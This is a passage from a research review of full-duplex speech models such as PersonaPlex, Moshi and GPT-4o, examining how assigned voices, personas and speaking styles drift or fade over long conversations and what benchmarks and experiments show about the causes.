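PersonaPlex also has trouble in longer role-play with a scripted user. *RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems in conversations averaging about 22 turns, with questions designed to pull the assistant out of its role. PersonaPlex met 50.6% of the criteria for its persona and first failed one after 5.6 turns on average. The best system, a cascade with a 27-billion-parameter text model, met 80.3% and lasted 10.4 turns. With the same speech components but a 2-billion-parameter text model, the cascade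 met only 58.6%. Staying in character thus seems to depend heavily on the ability of the part that chooses the words.

### When the prompt drops out of the context

The prompts that set PersonaPlex's voice and role are at the start of its context, which covers only four minutes. Moshi has the same limit, but its voice comes from training. If PersonaPlex depends on its prompts to keep its voice and Moshi does not, PersonaPlex's voice should change more than Moshi's once a conversation passes four minutes.

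*Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* is the source of the figures in this comparison, which are based on 90 simulated conversations per model, each planned to last ten minutes. Similarity is again measured against the assistant's own first minute, and the error rates measure how far its speech departed from the text it had generated.

| Time in conversation | PersonaPlex: similarity | PersonaPlex: word errors | Moshi: similarity | Moshi: word errors |
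|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 minutes | 0.733 | 5.2% | 0.682 | 1.9% |
| 3–4 minutes | 0.698 | 6.9% | 0.654 | 2.3% |
| 5–6 minutes | 0.556 | 12.0% | 0.630 | 2.3% |
| 7–8 minutes | 0.327 | 24.3% | 0.590 | 1.8% |

The two voices were about equally steady for four minutes, after which PersonaPlex's changed much faster. By the last minute, its similarity was 0.284, and its conversation quality had fallen from 4.90 to 1.08 out of 5. This fast but gradual decline makes sense if the model continues from its own recent speech. After the original recording is gone, the context still contains four minutes of the model's imitation of it. The model would then imitate that imitation, and small errors can accumulate.

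PersonaPlex's speech was also becoming garbled, and a verification model may give garbled speech a low score even if the speaker is the same. The researchers trained a version of PersonaPlex for longer conversations and changed its memory so that the prompt always stayed in context. Its similarity was 0.630 in the tenth minute and still 0.587 in the twentieth. A version with similar training but without the new memory scored 0.518 in the tenth minute, although its speech matched its text slightly better, so garbling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the new memory also kept a compressed record of the earlier conversation, which could have helped as much as the prompt did.

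### Is a replaceable identity a thin mask?

The ease of replacing Moshi's voice fits the thin-mask view, which predicts that a little further training can move the default a long way. PersonaPlex can also take on voices that were not in its training dialogues. In one example from Roy and colleagues, it plays a role far outside those dialogues, an astronaut called Alex whose reactor is melting down, and sounds suitably urgent. They suspect that the ability to play such roles is left over from the text that Kyutai used to pretrain Helium, Moshi's language model. The example is a single chosen recording, but a general predictor should be able to produce this kind of character.

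However, NVIDIA trained PersonaPlex to follow its prompts, so the fact that it follows them is weak evidence for either view. Its behavior is more useful as evidence when the prompt is missing or when something in the conversation competes with it.

That evidence is mixed. The loss of the voice after four minutes suggests that PersonaPlex has no strong default voice to return to. The effect of a digressing partner also fits the thin-mask view, because the conversation led the model away from its prompt even though the prompt was still in the context. But the small talk suggests that PersonaPlex has some default behavior that a role description doesn't always override. This default seems to come from post-training, although it is not the character the developer asked for.

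Testing the original Moshi without any further training would be more informative than any of these results. Researchers could put a stranger's recording in Moshi's own audio stream and let it answer a question. If Moshi continued in the stranger's voice, the actor's voice was only its most likely output. If it returned to the actor's voice within a few words, Kyutai's training had established a firm default, which NVIDIA's training then loosened. *PersonaPlex* reports a similarity of 0.10 between Moshi's voice and the voice prompts but does not specify whether Moshi received the recordings.

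### Does a new voice change the character?

There appears to be no published experiment that changes only an assistant's voice prompt and measures its answers, values or adherence to a role. NVIDIA measured voice and role in separate tests, and Kim and colleagues gave each model one voice for the entire benchmark. Several other experiments are similar, but each varies something slightly different.

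Züfle and colleagues trained a version of F-Actor without the speaker embedding. Similarity to the requested voice fell from 0.54 to 0.36, and the score for following the topic fell from 2.78 to 2.53. Two other versions that kept the embedding but changed a different training detail had topic scores of 2.46 and 2.49, so the drop is only weak evidence that a clear voice helps the model stay on topic. The experiment also only removed the voice and did not test swapping it for another.

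*RoleBreak* varied the user's tone of voice while keeping the assistant's voice the same. Wang and colleagues re-recorded the same lines in neutral, angry, sad and happy tones and played them to PersonaPlex. The model met 50.6% of its persona criteria with a neutral user, 50.4% with a sad one, 54.6% with a happy one and 56.0% with an angry one. The user's tone may therefore have affected how well the model kept its character. However, Wang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary when the same test is repeated, and a difference of five points could partly be chance.

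The clearest evidence that a voice can affect what a model says comes from models that continue speech. *Speak Your Mind* (Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris et al., 2025) gave such models the openings of sentences in male and female voices and had a language model rate transcripts of the continuations. In one model, VAE-GSLM, the speaker's gender affected how capable and decisive the speaker seemed, and how well the mood of the continuation matched the opening. VAE-GSLM was the only model tested that could reproduce distinct voices. Making the voices breathy or creaky had no significant effect on the words.

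A general predictor of speakers should do this, because different people in its training data tend to say different things. This behavior also shows how a voice prompt could bring unwanted traits with it. But these models were continuing a person's sentence, not answering as an assistant. Post-training on random pairs of voices and roles, as in PersonaPlex, might weaken or remove the association.

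Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, tested the opposite direction, whether stereotypically masculine or feminine content changes how male or female an assistant sounds. They found no such effect in five models, which they say was almost guaranteed because all five answered in a fixed voice. But when the models had to state the speaker's gender, the content influenced the answers of all five. The worst model gave the voice little weight. It got the speaker's gender wrong in 90% of cases when a man talked about a stereotypically feminine subject or a woman about a masculine one, compared with 2% when voice and content matched.

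In a cascade, researchers can change the voice without directly affecting the character. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026) describes a classroom assistant that spoke with an Indian, British or African American accent. The language model and its instructions stayed the same, and the model received no information about the accent, so its answers could change only if the students spoke to it differently. This design is useful for studying how people react to a voice, but not whether the voice changes the model.

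PersonaPlex would be a good model for the missing experiment because it already sets voice and role with separate prompts. Researchers could pair each of the 50 service roles with 20 of the reserved voices and ask the same recorded questions, including some harmful requests to test the model's values. They would need to repeat each question several times in the same voice, since the model's answers vary by chance. If answers differed more between voices than between repetitions, the voice would be affecting the character. Running the test on both versions of PersonaPlex could show whether the Fisher calls, where each voice came with its own personality, had strengthened the link between voice and character.

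## Style amnesia: spoken manner that fades over a few turns

PersonaPlex keeps a requested voice for about four minutes, but a requested manner can disappear much sooner. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) told speech models to keep one way of speaking for a whole conversation, and several had begun to lose it by their second reply. They measured emotion, accent, volume and speed but not speaker similarity, so their results don't show whether the voice stayed the same.

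### How the experiment worked

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini Live, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, and StepFun's Step-Audio 2 mini. They wrote ten style instructions: speak sadly, happily, angrily or neutrally, with a North American or Indian accent, loudly or quietly, fast or slowly. They combined each instruction with 100 everyday topics, such as how to fight off sleepiness, to produce 1,000 conversations per model.

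The user's first message contained the instruction and the topic. A simulated user then continued the conversation, without repeating the instruction, until the model had replied four times. GPT-5 mini wrote this user's lines, prompted to chat casually in fewer than 20 words, and a text-to-speech system spoke them.

One classifier picked the most likely of the four emotions in each reply, and another chose between the two accents. As a baseline for speed and volume, the model read the text of its own reply aloud without a style instruction. A "fast" reply succeeded if it had more words per minute than this baseline, so a model that ignored the instruction would succeed about half the time. Three people also judged each of 720 clips. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the accent classifier scored 0.81 for agreement with them and the emotion classifier only 0.48, so the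 emotion figures are less precise.

The success rate at turn j for manner s is the percentage of conversations in which the reply has that manner:

IF_j(s) = 100 × (successful replies at turn j) / (conversations)

The degradation measure D averages how far the later turns fall below the first. With K assistant turns, four in this case, it is

D = [max(IF₁ − IF₂, 0) + … + max(IF₁ − IF_K, 0)] / (K − 1)

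For example, GPT-4o mini's success rates for sadness were 85%, 32%, 18% and 9%. The last three are 53, 67 and 76 points below the first turn's rate, an average drop of 65.3 points.

### What faded and what stayed

| Model | Requested manner | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Sad | 85 | 32 | 18 | 9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Indian accent | 89 | 57 | 35 | 26 | 49.7 |
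| GPT-4o mini | Angry | 39 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | Sad | 78 | 65 | 44 | 45 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | Indian accent | 100 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 1.7 |
| Gemini Live | Sad | 72 | 54 | 47 | 51 | 21.3 |
| Gemini Live | Indian accent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | Slow | 81 | 67 | 53 | 42 | 27.0 |

Fading is common but not universal. Gemini Live kept an Indian accent in every conversation but lost a sad tone in many, so a single model can keep some speaking styles much better than others.

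A model can have a low D without having kept its manner. Step-Audio 2 mini scored only 1.0 for anger because it sounded angry in 1% of first replies, so its rate could hardly fall. The formula also counts random falls but not random rises, so a model that succeeded in half of 100 conversations at every turn would still score nearly 3 on average.

For speed, comparing the two opposite instructions is more informative. In its first reply, Step-Audio 2 mini spoke faster than its own reading 89% of the time under the "fast" instruction and about 19% of the time under the "slow" one. By the fourth reply, these figures were 62% and 58%, so the instruction made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-Omni's speech seems to have slowed over the conversation whatever the user had asked for. Its success rate under the "slow" instruction rose steadily from 40% to 76%, but it also slowed down under the "fast"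 instruction.

The researchers also built a cascade from GPT-5 mini and a Google synthesiser, and its degradation never exceeded 3 points. This shows that the simulated conversations and automatic judges don't by themselves produce large declines. It doesn't show that cascades are better at keeping an instruction, because the synthesiser received the style instruction again at every turn. The cascade sounded sad in only 62% of first replies, compared with 85% for GPT-4o mini, although Lin and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on performance.

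### Stating the instruction without following it

To check whether the manner fades because the models lose the instruction, the researchers asked them to restate it before each reply after the first. GPT-4o did so correctly every time, Gemini Live in at least 97% of cases, and GPT-4o mini in at least 93%. GPT-4o mini was always right for sadness, the manner it lost most completely. Only Step-Audio 2 mini often failed, restating the instruction correctly in 55% to 89% of cases.

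GPT-4o mini usually sounded sad at first, so the problem isn't just an inability to produce the right sound. A text model's analysis of the transcripts showed that anger and sadness faded from the words as well as the sound, so whatever weakens the instruction seems to affect word choice too.

Fraile Navarro found a similar gap in text, where an agent could have Paul's history in its context without speaking as Paul. The speech result is in one way more striking, because these models could state exactly how they were supposed to speak. Asking an assistant what style it should use is therefore a poor test of whether it will keep to that style.

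The models followed the instruction better after restating it. GPT-4o mini's degradation fell from 65.3 to 30.3 points for sadness and from 49.7 to 14.9 for the Indian accent. GPT-4o's fell from 26.7 to 14.9 for sadness, while Gemini Live's fell only from 21.3 to 17.3. Restating may help simply because it puts the instruction near the end of the context again. The model might also restate the instruction in the requested manner and then continue from its own example. Asking the model to recall an unrelated fact from the first message instead would be a useful control.

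Lee, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *From Awareness to Adherence*, propose that spoken-dialogue models often register the relevant part of a conversation but that habits learned in training outweigh it. They use the model's attention to find the most relevant earlier exchange, then predict each word with and without it. If p₁ is the probability with the exchange and p₀ the probability without it, the adjusted score is

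log p₀ + α(log p₁ − log p₀)

With α = 2.5, an exchange that would normally double a word's probability multiplies it by about 5.7, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This raised the share of fully successful answers from 26% to 39% in Qwen3-Omni and from 26% to 34% in MiMo-Audio. The tests covered facts and consistency in written answers, so they support the same account of spoken manner only by analogy. Applying the method to audio tokens, with and without the style instruction, would test that account directly.

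### System messages

Lin and colleagues tried five of their style instructions in both the system message and the user's message. The style mostly faded sooner when the instruction was in the system message, even though that message is meant to govern the whole conversation.

| Model and manner | Turn 1, user message | Turn 1, system message | Turn 4, user message | Turn 4, system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
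| GPT-4o, sad | 78% | 39% | 45% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, Indian accent | 100% | 50% | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini, sad | 85% | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini, Indian accent | 89% | 0% | 26% | 2% |

GPT-4o's accent seemed almost permanent when the user had asked for it, but it nearly vanished within four turns when the request came from the system message.

One possible reason is that the post-training data had many requests for a tone of voice in user messages but few in system messages. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o to copy its voice from a recording in the system message, but that wouldn't necessarily teach it to follow written instructions there about how to speak. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, because OpenAI hasn't published the data.

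Step-Audio 2 mini may be an exception for speed. When the instruction was in the system message instead of a user message, the "fast" and "slow" conditions differed less at first, but most of that difference remained at the fourth turn. A system message may have a weaker but longer-lasting effect on this model, although 100 conversations per condition are too few to be sure.

A system prompt was enough to keep Fraile Navarro's text agent in character, but it may be much less reliable for defining how a character sounds.

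### The default manner

The models were best at maintaining a happy tone or a North American accent. Lin and colleagues suspected that these were the models' defaults, so they examined conversations where the instruction concerned only speed or volume. The emotion classifier labelled between 52% and 94% of those replies happy, depending on the model, and most of the rest neutral. The accent was North American in at least 99% of replies from every model except Step-Audio 2 mini, at 77%.

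These defaults also help explain what a model's manner fades to. Neutral speech made up 24.5% of GPT-4o mini's replies in the speed and volume conversations. When the user asked for a neutral tone, the rate fell from 45% to 27%, almost back to that level. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate fell from 41% to 18%, below its default of 22%. Both models seem to drift towards cheerfulness rather than flat speech.

GPT-4o and Gemini Live returned only partway to their default manner. Both still sounded sad about half the time in the fourth turn after a request for sadness, although sad and angry replies together made up less than 9% of their default speech.

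The method has two weaknesses. An instruction to speak loudly or fast may make speech sound happier, so these conversations don't show how the model would sound with no instruction at all. The accent classifier also had only two options, North American and Indian, so it would have had to label a Scottish accent as one of those.

*SPEARBench* (2026), a benchmark of naturalness in speech models, covers more dialects and also reports a strong North American tendency in most of the models tested, though classifier bias may explain part of this. The accents of the models' answers correlated little or not at all with those of the questions, so the models did not adopt the user's accent. This somewhat supports the idea of a default that context doesn't easily change.

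### Attention to the instruction

To look for a mechanism, Lin and colleagues measured attention in Step-Audio 2 mini, whose weights are public. When a model produces a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The share of attention on the "slow" instruction fell from 8.55% in the first reply to 1.70%, 0.90% and 0.59% in the next three. The figures for the "fast" instruction were nearly the same.

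The decline in attention is only correlated with the loss of manner. As a conversation grows, attention is spread over more tokens, so the instruction's share would probably fall even in a model that followed it perfectly. A small share can also have a large effect if the model has already carried the instruction's meaning into later parts of its internal activity. The timing doesn't match closely either, since attention to "slow" fell by four fifths between the first two replies, whereas the success rate dropped by similar amounts at each turn.

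The recall experiment gives another reason to doubt this explanation. Step-Audio 2 mini correctly restated the speed instructions in 57% to 83% of cases, which put them back near the end of its context. But its degradation barely changed, from 27.0 to 29.0 points for "fast" and from 27.0 to 24.7 for "slow". If distance from the instruction were the main cause, restating it should have helped more. Researchers could test the explanation by artificially raising attention to the instruction in later replies and checking whether the manner returned.

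### A settled manner or a common one?

The model returns to its default without being asked to stop sounding sad, which is evidence for the stable-identity view, at least for manner. Most of the sadness in GPT-4o mini's speech disappeared immediately, whereas on the simplest thin-mask view, a sad first reply should make a sad second reply more likely.

In a further experiment, the user asked for anger in the first message and sadness in the second. GPT-4o sounded sad in 82% of its second replies but in only 40% of its fourth. It never returned to anger, so the sadness did not fade simply because the first instruction had regained its influence. The evidence would be stronger for an emotion that GPT-4o expressed more reliably, since it had sounded angry in only 33% of its first replies.

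Assigned personas also fade in text. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues found in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) that answers given in a persona become more like the model's ordinary answers. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), deliberately cold personas became warmer in all three models tested.

The strongest reason for caution is that cheerful American English may be the most common manner in the training data. A general predictor that has stopped giving much weight to an instruction would also fall back on the most common manner. This objection matters most if the manner comes from pretraining. If the assistant became cheerful through the developers' post-training data, its habit is no less settled for having been learned from frequent examples.

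The simulated user's casual chat about everyday matters may also have pulled the models towards an ordinary tone, since a model that predicts speech from context would become casual too. The researchers also do not specify whether every model received the audio of its own earlier replies or only the text. A model with only the text would have little evidence that it had been speaking sadly.

Step-Audio 2 mini would be a good model for distinguishing between these explanations because its base version is public. Researchers could give the base and assistant versions the same sad opening, keep its audio in the context, and compare how each responds to a casual user and a sad one. If the base model stayed sad while the assistant became cheerful, post-training would be the likely cause. If both changed only with the casual user, the context would be a better explanation than a settled manner.

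### Newer models and spoken role play

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment on the models of late 2026. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a narrower comparison. Newer systems were asked to whisper and judged on the audio signal, so announcing a whisper in a normal voice counted as failure. Gemini Live whispered in eight of ten cases, GPT-Live and GPT-Realtime in two each, and Moshi and PersonaPlex in none. There is therefore still a gap between what systems say they are doing and how they speak, but this test doesn't show whether a whisper lasts over several turns. With only ten requests, a score of two is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%.

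Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *StyleBench*, tested changes of manner over three turns. The model first answered normally, and the user then asked twice for a stronger or weaker version of a style. Kimi-Audio produced a clear and correct change towards anger in 69% of cases at the second turn but only 16% at the third. This resembles style amnesia, but it probably happened because Kimi-Audio often changed so much at the first request that it had little room to change further. It still scored higher than the other models at the second turn for every emotion, which Zhao and colleagues link to training data made for style control.

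*SteerDuplex* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training matters. It tested models on ordinary tasks combined with requests about tone, persona, accent, speed and length. Moshi met every criterion for how the reply should sound in 20.6% of cases, and PersonaPlex in 16.4%. A version of Moshi fine-tuned partly on such requests reached 65.1%. The network could therefore vary its manner much more than its original training had taught it to, although this test also scored single requests, not whether the manner lasted over several turns.

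Lin and colleagues left out role play because they had no reliable automatic judge for it. Other researchers have since tested longer role play, but they mostly measure character better than manner. *SpeechRole* (2025) provides 98 roles and scores expressiveness as well as faithfulness to the role, but its test conversations average fewer than two turns. *Speech-DRAME* (2025) evaluates single replies and leaves persona persistence to future work. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) has longer conversations but doesn't score the audio itself.

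*RoleBreak*, with its much longer conversations, comes closest to filling this gap. Wang and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the assistant's voice expressed an emotion that suited the scene. All nine systems scored between 10.0 and 14.7 out of 100. Picking one of the eight emotions at random would score about 12.5 if only one were acceptable. The larger text model, which greatly helped the cascade stay in character, raised its emotion score only from 13.0 to 14.1. These scores are averages over whole conversations, so they show that expression was weak but not whether it faded. Without a score for human actors, it is also unclear how much of the weakness is due to the classifier.

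Training a model to stay in character can leave out its manner of speaking. Wu and colleagues rewarded CharDuplex for staying in character during reinforcement learning, but a language model judged this from the text. To save work, they didn't generate the assistant's audio at that stage. A system trained this way could become very consistent in what its character says without learning to sound like that character.

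Tests over tens of minutes are also hard because full-duplex models may stop producing sensible speech before anyone can judge their manner. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* traces much of this to the models discarding the stored result for the first frame of a conversation. Keeping that result and discouraging repeated words eliminated gibberish from replays of up to an hour in Moshi and PersonaPlex, without retraining. PersonaPlex still fell silent for long periods in 47.5% of runs, so a long test of its manner would need to report how often it spoke.
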